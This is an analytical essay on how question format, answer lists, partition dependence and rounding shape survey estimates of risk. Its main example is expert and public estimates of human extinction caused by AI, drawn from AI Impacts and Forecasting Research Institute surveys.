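A risk ladder is a chart that places risks on a vertical scale, with likelier risks higher up. Designers of health information use ladders to show readers how a new risk compares with familiar ones. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, tested whether ladders also help people make their own estimates. In three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of various hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants saw a ladder in the first experiment, and some saw a set of comparison risks in the other two.

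The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates. Neither the ladder nor the comparison risks reduced this effect or made people's numbers agree more closely with the ratings the same hazards received on other scales. The comparison risks did tend to reduce gross overestimation of rare events, but they had less effect on estimates for more likely hazards. Persoskie and Downs take this to mean that comparisons can spread people's answers over a wider range without removing the effect of the scale.

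The Forecasting Research Institute's public survey left open whether the format or the list of reference events had lowered the answers. These results help answer that question by showing that both matter for everyday hazards. The format changes estimates even when people see comparisons, and comparisons lower the highest estimates of rare events. A survey designer who adds reference events to a 1-in-X question should not expect them to cancel the effect of the format.

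Format effects also appear among people who know the hazard well. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of Scottish avalanche forecasts, most with more than five years' experience of winter sports. They asked how likely a person crossing a steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each of five danger levels. They randomly assigned 320 people to answer as a percentage, as a number of slopes out of 100 or as a number of days out of 100. All three groups used the same slider, marked from 0 to 100 in whole numbers.

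The answers differed by format only at the two lowest danger levels, where the probabilities were smallest. The clearest difference was between percentages and days at the lowest level, where the format accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's answers. This effect was modest compared with the gaps in the lethality experiment, but the two formats here were also more alike, since 5% and 5 days out of 100 use the same number. A smaller group of professional avalanche forecasters gave estimates much like the public's, and both groups tended to overestimate the chance of triggering an avalanche.

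These results don't show that the 1-in-X format, or odds, is better in general. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe an experiment in which students forecast events over the next two months, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar. Of the 36 students, 29 were better calibrated with probabilities than with odds, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The chapter recommends probabilities for untrained forecasters and warns against asking people who don't bet to answer in odds. But currency forecasts don't involve one-in-a-million events, so this advice may not hold for very small risks.

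### Reading a probability is a different task

Much of the research on percentages and frequencies is about people reading a number that someone else chose. For *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,520 people in the UK to study how to tell people their chance of dying if they caught the disease. They recommend giving percentages first and adding the number of deaths to expect among 10,000 similar people, because that format makes the risk seem higher. The effects were generally small. Adding the chances of other risks, much as the institute did with its reference events, was less helpful than describing people at higher and lower risk from COVID-19.

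Pighin (2023) summarises several studies in which a probability seemed larger in the 1-in-X format than as a percentage or a ratio with bigger numbers. In one, more people wanted to buy a lottery ticket when the chance of winning was given as "1 in 27" than as "3.7%". But Schneider and colleagues cite work in which "10 in 200" seemed riskier than "1 in 20", the opposite of the pattern Pighin describes. Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number?*, found that people saw COVID-19 as a greater risk when they read the total number of cases than when they read the cases per some relatively small number of people.

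A format that makes a risk seem larger may not make it easier to understand. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reports an experiment in which people understood weather forecasts better when they read "10% chance" than "1 time in 10", although some psychologists have argued that frequencies are easier to understand than probabilities. In related experiments, the format mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision. People who had to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made far more errors when they read the probability of winds below 20 knots.

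Reading studies give some support to the idea that people choose smaller probabilities in the 1-in-X format because the same risk sounds bigger there. The public's extinction estimates were lower in that format, and so were lethality estimates given as survivors per death. But the effects that Freeman and colleagues found among readers are too small to explain a 750,000-fold drop. Readers shown "5%" or "1 in 20" start from the same number, whereas people producing an estimate can write almost anything.

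### Do the lessons carry over to AI extinction?

The main reason to think so is that people estimating deaths from diabetes and people estimating the chance of extinction by AI both have to turn a feeling about a risk into a number. The format can change the answer 200-fold for car accidents, which everyone has heard about and many have experienced, so it seems unlikely to matter less for an event nobody has experienced. The two starting figures also had the most influence on the rarest causes of death, about which people presumably knew least. In the tests with pairs, students were most accurate about words, less accurate about occupations and least accurate about deaths, and Lichtenstein and colleagues thought differences in exposure might explain this. If so, people would probably be even less accurate about extinction by AI, to which they have had no exposure.

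Expertise may not help much either. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies comparing experts' and laypeople's judgements of risk, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Experts tend to do well where they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but feedback is not enough if people ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did. AI researchers have had no feedback on extinction forecasts.

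The strongest objection to applying these lessons to AI concerns the direction of the error. Researchers know from death certificates that people overestimate deaths from botulism. To say that people overestimate the probability of extinction by AI in the same way, one has to assume that it is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute. If the true probability were 10%, an estimate of 5% would be too low and 1 in 30 million would be disastrously low. The survivors-per-death format also produced low answers for heart attacks, and they were 124 times too low. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low.

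People may also arrive at the two kinds of estimate differently. Someone estimating deaths from lightning can think of news stories, acquaintances and other causes of death. Estimating the chance of extinction by AI requires judging an argument about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will act against human interests and whether anyone could stop them. A person who accepts each step with moderate confidence can multiply the probabilities and reach 5%, without having to turn a vague feeling into a number, so their answer should depend less on the format. This objection is stronger for the tournament's participants, who debated the question for months, than for members of the public who answered a survey in one sitting.

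The effect of format was also much smaller for known death rates than for extinction. The largest gap between two formats in the lethality experiment was about 220-fold, for car accidents. The drop in the public's extinction estimates was more than 3,000 times as large. None of the conditions in the lethality experiment had a death rate below 1 in 100,000 cases, so the answers had less room to fall. The list of reference events and people's lack of any knowledge about extinction may also explain some of the difference, but the experiments on known death rates can't show how much each contributed.

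They therefore provide fairly strong evidence that estimates are unstable, but almost no evidence about which format produces better estimates of extinction risk. If a format made people's estimates of lightning deaths more accurate, that would be a reason to try it on AI, though a weaker one if the format worked mainly by lowering everyone's answers. A more convincing test would include both very rare and fairly common events, without telling people which were which, and would count in a format's favour only if estimates of both improved.

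When a forecast concerns the distant future and nobody can check it against an outcome, Wright and colleagues advise researchers to at least make sure that a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability and don't contradict one another. Someone who gives 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, without changing their mind, is being incoherent. That is a good reason to ask them to think again, but it doesn't show which number they should give up.

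## Choosing from a list: violence-risk scales and two recent AI surveys

In the experiments on death rates, people wrote down their own numbers. Many surveys instead ask respondents to choose from a list of answers, which is quicker and rules out absurd replies. But respondents may treat the list as a hint about which answers are sensible. Some of the best evidence for this comes from psychiatry.

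### How likely is this patient to harm someone?

In most American states, people can be sent to a mental hospital against their will only if they are mentally disordered and dangerous. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, examined how people judge that danger. They wrote 32 short descriptions of imaginary patients by varying eight features, such as whether the patient had ever assaulted anyone, often became angry or had delusions. One patient was a 25-year-old bus driver with no history of assault and many friends. Participants judged the probability that each patient would harm someone in the next three years. They also said whether the patient was dangerous and whether they would force the patient into treatment.

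The 191 participants, mostly students, had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper. Half of them circled a value from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other half chose from a list with many small values: less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, then steps of five up to 40%, and "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan then gave eight of the descriptions to 137 forensic clinicians, most of them psychologists, with a median of 12 years in practice.

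| | Laypeople, 0–100 list | Laypeople, small-value list | Clinicians, 0–100 list | Clinicians, small-value list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm | 44% | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| Answers of 10% or less | 11% | about two thirds | 20% | 49% |
| Answers above 40% | 48% | 3% | 45% | 9% |
| Answers of "dangerous" | 37% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Answers in favour of coercion | 49% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

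The small-value list cut the laypeople's mean by a factor of 3.7 and the clinicians' by a factor of 2.2. Slovic and Monahan describe the effect as almost as large among the clinicians, which is fair in percentage points (32 for laypeople and 22 for clinicians) but generous in ratios. By either measure, the clinicians' professional experience did not prevent the effect.

Both lists let people say that the risk was above 40%, but laypeople did so for about 3% of the patients on the small-value list and for nearly half on the other. The small-value list also let people report small probabilities that the other list had forced them to round, but this can't explain the difference, because neither list required rounding to say whether the risk was above 40%.

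Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had used the lists like rating scales, treating a number only as a position between the bottom and the top. The tables in their paper support this for laypeople, whose average answer was 44% of the way up the 0–100 list and about 40% of the way up the small-value list. The median probability of harm at which people began to call a patient dangerous was 60% on the 0–100 list and 20% on the small-value list, each about three fifths of the way up.

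The clinicians' average answer was 41% of the way up the 0–100 list and 51% of the way up the small-value list, about one option higher than if they had kept to the same position. They seem to have noticed that the numbers were small and compensated a little, but not nearly enough to give the same probabilities on both lists.

As in the lethality experiment, the patients' ranking was much the same on both lists. The correlation between the mean probabilities on the two lists was 0.95 across the 32 patients judged by laypeople and 0.99 across the eight judged by clinicians. If a participant gave one patient a 10% probability of harming someone and another 20%, Slovic and Monahan would trust the order but not the numbers.

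The results also bear on Karger's suggestion that people's views about what to do may not depend on how researchers elicit their probabilities. The small-value list halved the clinicians' probabilities but had no systematic effect on whether they called a patient dangerous or favoured coercion. Laypeople became somewhat less inclined to do either after using it, but these changes were small compared with the drop in their probabilities. A policymaker who had agreed in advance to act above a 20% risk would have treated many of these patients differently depending on the list, while the clinicians' own recommendations would have stayed the same.

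Slovic and Monahan acknowledged that imaginary patients might put clinicians at a disadvantage, and suggested that instruction in probability or questions about frequencies might help. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, tried both remedies using summaries of real hospital cases. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association for forensic psychiatry, and 409 (28%) replied. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They again gave lower probabilities when the list had more small values. Neither instruction nor asking how many similar patients would commit violence eliminated the effect.

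Clinicians gave lower estimates when asked for frequencies than when asked for probabilities, but for the same estimate, they rated the patient as a higher risk if they had expressed it as a frequency. Patients also seemed more dangerous to readers when their risk was described as a frequency rather than as the equivalent probability. Slovic and colleagues attributed this to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind, since "10 out of 100 patients" makes people picture ten violent patients. This fits the explanation, raised earlier for the public's extinction estimates, that people choose a smaller number in a format where each number sounds worse.

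### What respondents infer from the options

A list of answers can change what people report even when it includes the answer they want to give, though researchers often assume otherwise. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked 132 adults how long they watched television each day, using one of two lists. One ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". People could report watching more than two and a half hours on either list, but 16.2% of those given the shorter times did so, compared with 37.5% of those given the longer times.

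The proposed explanation is that respondents assume the researcher knows how people usually behave and has written the list to match, with typical answers in the middle and unusual ones at the ends. They then place themselves within that range. People who saw the shorter times also estimated that the average person watched less, which supports the idea that they treat the list as information about typical behavior. They also rated television as more important in their own lives, presumably because their answers fell near the top of the list and they concluded that they watched more than most people.

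It is reasonable for survey respondents to draw information from the list of answers. In ordinary conversation, people expect what others say to be relevant and informative, and Schwarz and Hippler (1990) argue in *Response Alternatives* that respondents expect the same of the printed answers. People don't remember each evening of television separately, so most have to estimate how much they watch, and the list is one of the few clues they have.

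If that is right, a list should matter more when people have less to go on. *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on frequency reports* describes three experiments with 372 undergraduates on watching television and drinking beer. The results suggested that the options have more influence when people can recall fewer specific occasions, and counted against the rival explanation that people avoid certain options to make a good impression. *Asking Difficult Questions* (Bless, Bohner and colleagues, 1992) found that the influence also increases with the difficulty of the question. Lists may therefore strongly influence answers about human extinction from AI, since the question is very difficult and people have no past occasions to recall.

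Imagine two lists for the probability of extinction caused by AI. One has ten equal ranges, starting with 0–10% and 10–20%. The other has seven:

- below 1 in 1 million
- 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000
- 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000
- 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000
- 1 in 1,000 to 1%
- 1% to 10%
- above 10%

A respondent might think extinction is unlikely but not want to sound dismissive of the danger. On the list of equal ranges, the lowest option looks like the view of the most confident sceptics, so this person would pick 10–20%. On the other list, the same reasoning would lead them to the second option, between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000. The two answers differ by a factor of at least 10,000 even though the person's attitude hasn't changed.

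A list whose lowest option is 0–10% should therefore push estimates up, because it makes answers above 10% look ordinary. A list with several options below 1% lets people express small probabilities, but it should also lead some respondents who would otherwise have said 5% to choose one of those options.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice. Participants in the violence experiments judged 8 or 32 patients on one list, and anyone trying to distinguish between that many patients has good reason to use all the options. An extinction survey may ask about only one event. The television question also asked about only one thing, and the list changed the share of heavy viewers by a factor of about two. A person who has already settled on 5% can also pick the range that contains it.

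### A Harvard audience and seven ranges

A survey from March 2026 shows how much a list can leave out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard University. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions.

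Before and after the event, attendees gave the probability that AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges:

| Range | Label | Midpoint used in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
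| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Respondents chose from ranges, and both figures are midpoints that Kestin and Soares assigned to those ranges, so the true median after the event could have been anywhere between 60% and 80%.

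The jump of 20 percentage points also looks bigger than the typical change. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because every answer in a range is counted at its midpoint, a change from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points and a change from 41% to 59% as zero.

The list loses much more information at the low end. All four tournament medians for extinction caused by AI would fall into the "under 5%" range, although the Harvard question also counted disempowerment. If an attendee's estimate had fallen from 4% to 1 in a million during the event, the survey would have recorded no change. This hardly affects the averages for an audience that mostly chose high ranges, but the same list would be nearly useless for comparing superforecasters with AI experts.

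The list may also have raised the answers. The median answer before the event was the middle option, where the television research would predict that people without a firm view end up, and the label "roughly a coin flip" suits someone who has no idea. Only 17% of attendees said they were very or completely confident in their first answer. But the list should have influenced newcomers most, and people's familiarity with the topic did not correlate significantly with their first estimates. This is weak evidence against a strong pull to the middle, since familiar attendees may have held middling views for other reasons.

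Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers typed their own numbers, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The ranges alone are unlikely to explain the gap between that mean and the audience's 50.5%. If the list had inflated the audience's mean by as much as the 0–100 list inflated the clinicians' relative to the small-value list, the 50.5% would correspond to about 23%, still well above the researchers' mean. The assumption of unimpeded development may also have raised estimates, and AI had become much more capable between the two surveys.

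The audience was also self-selected. These people chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and only about half of them completed both surveys. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey with the same wording. The audience's 70% median is therefore weak evidence of what the public thinks.

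The rise in the estimates is easier to interpret than their level. The same people saw the same list both times, so the ranges alone can't have caused the rise. The event may have changed people's minds, though Kestin and Soares note that some attendees may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker.

### Three scenarios of AI progress

Options can be descriptions as well as numbers. Bouchard's main criticism of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was about a question with three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. The question is about AI progress rather than catastrophe, but the dispute is relevant here because it was about how a list of options affects respondents.

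In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and companies can expect it to resolve most customer complaints. Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. Bouchard objected that the list had no option for little or no progress, so someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose a scenario with considerable advances. Bouchard also worried that the list would anchor everyone else. By calling this scenario "slow" and putting it at the bottom, the institute implied that anything less would be unusual. Schwarz and Hippler's review of survey research somewhat supports this worry. People rarely report an opinion that is missing from a list, even when they can choose "other", and this question had no such option.

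A co-author of the panel's report replied that the question asked which scenario would best match reality. A forecaster who expected stagnation could sensibly choose "slow", because it was the closest of the three. The co-author added that the question was not meant to capture extremes, that other questions in the survey covered a wider range, and that more scenarios would burden respondents and make their answers worse. Some people on the panel thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard answered that the best-match wording doesn't remove the anchor. The wording gives a forecaster who expects stagnation a valid answer, but the list can still influence one who is unsure what to expect.

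Because the question asked for the best match, a high figure for "slow" can include forecasters who expect much less progress than that scenario describes, so readers can't take it as support for the scenario's details. The co-author agreed that the institute should have mentioned the wording when it presented the results, and promised to add it.

The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

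Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI progress by 2030 will be hard to classify, with half of the panel calling it slow and half moderate. Another is certain that the panel will be unanimous, but thinks "slow" and "moderate" are equally likely. Both should answer 50% for "slow", but only the second forecaster's answer is a probability that progress will be slow. A predicted share equals a probability only if the panel will be almost unanimous, and experts who disagree about what AI can do today may well disagree in 2030.

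The co-author defended the original presentation. The institute wanted to reward accurate forecasts, so it needed a way to settle the question, and the panel's later judgement provided one. In the co-author's view, the results could still be presented as probabilities that reality would best match each scenario, provided the institute said so. In early December 2025 the institute nevertheless changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard welcomed the correction, which did not change the three options.

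Settling the question this way makes the effect of the list harder to detect. The panel members who vote in 2030 will see the same three scenarios, and the list may influence them too. A forecaster who predicts their votes correctly will score well even if most of them would have preferred a fourth option. To measure the effect, the institute could randomly give some forecasters a fourth scenario with little progress and see how far the other shares fall. That result would need careful interpretation because of partition dependence, in which people shift their probabilities towards an equal share for each listed outcome. Any fourth scenario might receive some of the total simply because it is listed.

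## Sharing 100 points and rounding to 5%: the AI Impacts catastrophe questions

Partition dependence may affect one of the most widely quoted numbers about AI, the 5% chance that the median researcher gives to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. AI Impacts gets this number by asking researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes. 5% is also a round number, the kind people write when they have only a rough figure in mind.

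### Five boxes and one box

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows both layouts as respondents saw them. One question is about the long-run effect on humanity, assuming that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It has a box for each of five outcomes: extremely good, good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance and extremely bad. The example given for the best outcome is fast-growing human flourishing, and the example for the worst is human extinction.

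Each of the five boxes starts at 0%, a running total appears underneath, and the numbers must add up to 100%. Near the end of the survey, respondents use a single empty box with a percent sign to give the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

In 2023 nearly everyone answered the five-box question and one of three versions of the single-box question, assigned at random. One version asked about AI advances in general, another asked about human inability to control AI, and the third set a 100-year limit. The table combines results from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

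| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five boxes, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Single box, AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Single box, inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Single box, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These are the latest results AI Impacts has reported in full. It also ran the survey in 2024 and described those results in its FAQ as coming soon.

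The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016 and 2022 as well. A different survey in 2019 used the same five outcomes, and its 524 AI researchers gave a median of 2%. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean answer to the general single-box question hardly changed, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023, although only 149 people answered it in 2022.

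The two layouts give the same median, but the single box gives a higher mean because its high answers are higher. Only one respondent in ten put 25% or more on "extremely bad" in the five-box question. The layout may explain the difference, since a person who has already given large shares to four other outcomes has little left for the fifth, whereas a single box allows any number up to 100. But the two questions also describe the catastrophe differently, and that may be the cause instead.

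### The pull towards an equal share

Someone who knows nothing about five possible outcomes might reasonably give each 20%. Psychologists call this equal split an ignorance prior. Partition dependence is the tendency for people's answers to depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, even when they know something about them.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that the wording of a question alone can shift people's probability estimates. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the coming week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, with an equal share of one half. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, with an equal share of one seventh. Both questions concern the same event, but in four studies people's answers to questions like these leaned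 towards the equal share suggested by the wording.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied the lists that professional analysts use to collect probabilities. They proposed that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis, who are experts in probability, showed it.

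Respondents here assign a probability to every outcome, and the number of outcomes distorts their estimates. With the television and violence-risk lists, the problem was different because respondents picked one answer and could infer from the list what was normal.

A simple linear formula describes the pull:

answer = w/n + (1 − w)p

Here p is the probability the person would give without bias, n is the number of outcomes they have in mind, and w is the weight they put on the equal share, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (pure guessing). Suppose p is 1% and w is 0.2. With five outcomes, the answer is 0.2/5 + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. If the person thinks only of "it happens" and "it doesn't", there are two outcomes and the answer is 0.2/2 + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. The next table applies the same weight to other values of p.

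| Unbiased belief | Answer with five outcomes | Answer with two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

With this weight, beliefs of 1 in 30 million and 0.1% give almost the same answer, even though the second is 30,000 times the first. The pull toward the equal share raises probabilities below it and lowers those above it.

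The weight of 0.2 is invented, so these figures illustrate a possible bias and do not measure one in the AI Impacts survey. Measuring the bias would take at least two different lists of outcomes, and the survey gave everyone the same five. The five-box and single-box questions can't serve as the two lists because they ask about different events. Even if they asked about the same event, solving for w would give inconsistent results. The mean answers of 9% and 16.2% would imply a weight of 0.24 and an unbiased mean of about 5.5%, while the medians, 5% in both layouts, would imply a weight of zero.

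If the formula is roughly right, the answers limit how large the bias can be. Nobody can answer less than w/n, the formula's result for an outcome the person thinks impossible. With a weight of 0.2 and two outcomes, the lowest possible answer is 10%, but 53% of the researchers who answered the general single-box question gave less than that. Those researchers either had a smaller weight or did not think of the question as a choice between two outcomes. Someone who writes 1% in that box can have a weight of at most 0.02. The bias could still matter for people who answered 5%, whose weight could be as high as 0.1 in the single box and 0.25 in the five-box question. With a weight of 0.25, someone who believed extinction was impossible would still put 5% on "extremely bad".

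If partition dependence is weaker among people who know more, it should raise estimates most among researchers who have barely considered the effects of very advanced AI. According to AI Impacts, the researchers in 2023 who had given the topic little or very little thought had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. A strong partition effect on its own would produce the opposite pattern, but people who believe the risk is high may also be more inclined to think about it, which could hide the effect.

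The five boxes may also push estimates in the other direction, toward zero. Because each box starts at 0% and "extremely bad" comes last, a respondent who fills in the boxes from the top and reaches 100% early can leave the last one at 0%. A zero there could therefore mean only that the respondent had run out of points.

A cleaner test would randomly vary the list while keeping "extremely bad" the same. One group could see the current five outcomes and another ten, with the good and neutral outcomes split into finer steps. A person with a 1% belief and a weight of 0.2 would answer 4.8% on the short list and 2.8% on the long one. Splitting "extremely bad" into two outcomes should raise the total instead. On that six-outcome list, the same person's answers for the two would add up to about 7.5%.

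### How many people answered 5%

When respondents round, their answers cluster at a few values. The shares that Grace and colleagues published for the five-box question give an idea of the size of the cluster at 5%. They report that 57.8% of respondents put at least 5% on "extremely bad", 37.8% put at least 10% on it and about one in ten put at least 25% on it. So 42.2% of respondents gave it less than 5%, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and about 28% gave it at least 10% but less than 25%.

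| Probability of "extremely bad" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

About 540 people therefore answered at least 5% but less than 10%. Most of them probably wrote exactly 5, since few people write 6, 7, 8 or 9 when dividing up 100 points. The layout encourages this, because if the other four numbers are multiples of five, the last one must be too. A respondent who wants to give "extremely bad" 1% has to put an awkward number such as 24% or 39% somewhere else.

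The number of zeros is harder to determine. Since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, at most 36% put 0 on "extremely bad". Since 42% answered below 5%, at least 6% chose a number above 0 but below 5%.

For the single box, the preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the interquartile range, which is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. It was 19 percentage points for the general version, 29 for the version about control and 19.9 for the version with a 100-year limit. People favour round numbers, so these distances almost certainly come from the pairs of answers 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%. If so, at least a quarter of the 1,321 people who answered the general version gave 1% or less, and at least a quarter of the 655 who answered the version with the 100-year limit gave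 0.1% or less.

The percent box evidently didn't limit people to whole numbers, since a good number of researchers entered decimals. Those who answered 5% could have given a smaller number, and many of their colleagues did.

The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" matters because so many people answered exactly 10%, the most common two-digit answer. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results, but only "at least" can be right for the question about control. The median answer to that question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of people had answered more than 10%.

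Answers can also cluster at one number because people misunderstand the question. Another part of the 2023 survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. A zero in the catastrophe questions might occasionally be the same kind of mistake.

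### Inferring how coarsely a person rounds

Several answers from the same person can suggest how precisely they meant an answer of 5%, which that answer alone can't. Manski and Molinari (2010) developed this idea in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*. They used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of many events, such as living to a certain age.

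The method finds the coarsest rounding rule that fits all of a person's answers to a group of questions. If every answer is 0, 50 or 100, the person seems to be using only three levels. Otherwise, they seem to be rounding to the nearest ten if every answer is a multiple of ten or, failing that, to the nearest five if every answer is a multiple of five. The method replaces each answer with the range of beliefs that would round to it. For a person who rounds to the nearest five, "5%" stands for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%.

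Three imaginary researchers filling in AI Impacts' five boxes show how the same number can have different meanings.

| Researcher | Five answers, from extremely good to extremely bad | Apparent rounding | Range for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 40, 30, 20, 0 | nearest 10 | 0% to 5% |
| B | 20, 35, 25, 15, 5 | nearest 5 | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| C | 12, 41, 29, 13, 5 | nearest 1 | 4.5% to 5.5% |

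Researchers B and C both wrote 5, but C's answer is much more precise. Researcher A wrote 0, yet A and B may both believe 4%. Five answers are few for this purpose, especially when they have to sum to 100, but most respondents gave other percentages too. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, so anyone could apply the method to them.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) later refined the method in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study*. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. A person may answer 40 or 60 for moderately likely events but distinguish between 1, 2 and 3 for unlikely ones. People's rounding habits varied somewhat by topic but tended to persist from one survey wave to the next.

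This finding is a reason to take 5% fairly literally in the AI Impacts answers. Researcher B's answers of 20, 35, 25 and 15 suggest rounding to the nearest five, but B may well have used a finer scale for the last box. If so, B meant something close to 5%, and the range of 2.5% to 7.5% is too wide. The finding doesn't extend to much smaller probabilities, though. Older Americans gave whole percentages for events such as their own survival, so their answers can't show whether a person who writes 1% could tell it apart from 0.01%.

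### A median that stays at 5%

Rounding can raise the median. Suppose seven people believe that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 8%. If each rounds to the nearest multiple of five, the median rises from 3% to 5%.

| | Beliefs | Rounded answers | Median belief | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 3% | 5% |
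| Every belief doubled | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 | 6% | 5% |
| Every belief halved | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 1.5% | 0% |

Rounding to the nearest 5% keeps people in the same order, so the median answer is the middle person's belief after rounding. It stays at 5% as long as that belief is between 2.5% and 7.5%, and jumps when the belief moves outside that range. Everyone in the group could therefore become twice as worried without changing the median answer, although it could drop to zero if they all became half as worried.

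Rounding distorts the mean less, because some people round up and others round down, and most of the errors cancel out. In the example, the mean belief is 3.5% and the mean answer is 3.6%. After the doubling, they are 7% and 6.4%. The share answering at least 10% also rises, from one person in seven to three. A few very high answers can still distort the mean, so it helps to report all three measures.

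The real survey seems to contain an example. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell by about a third and the share answering at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, while the median stayed at 5%. Anyone who looked only at the median would have concluded that AI researchers' views had not changed. The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample.

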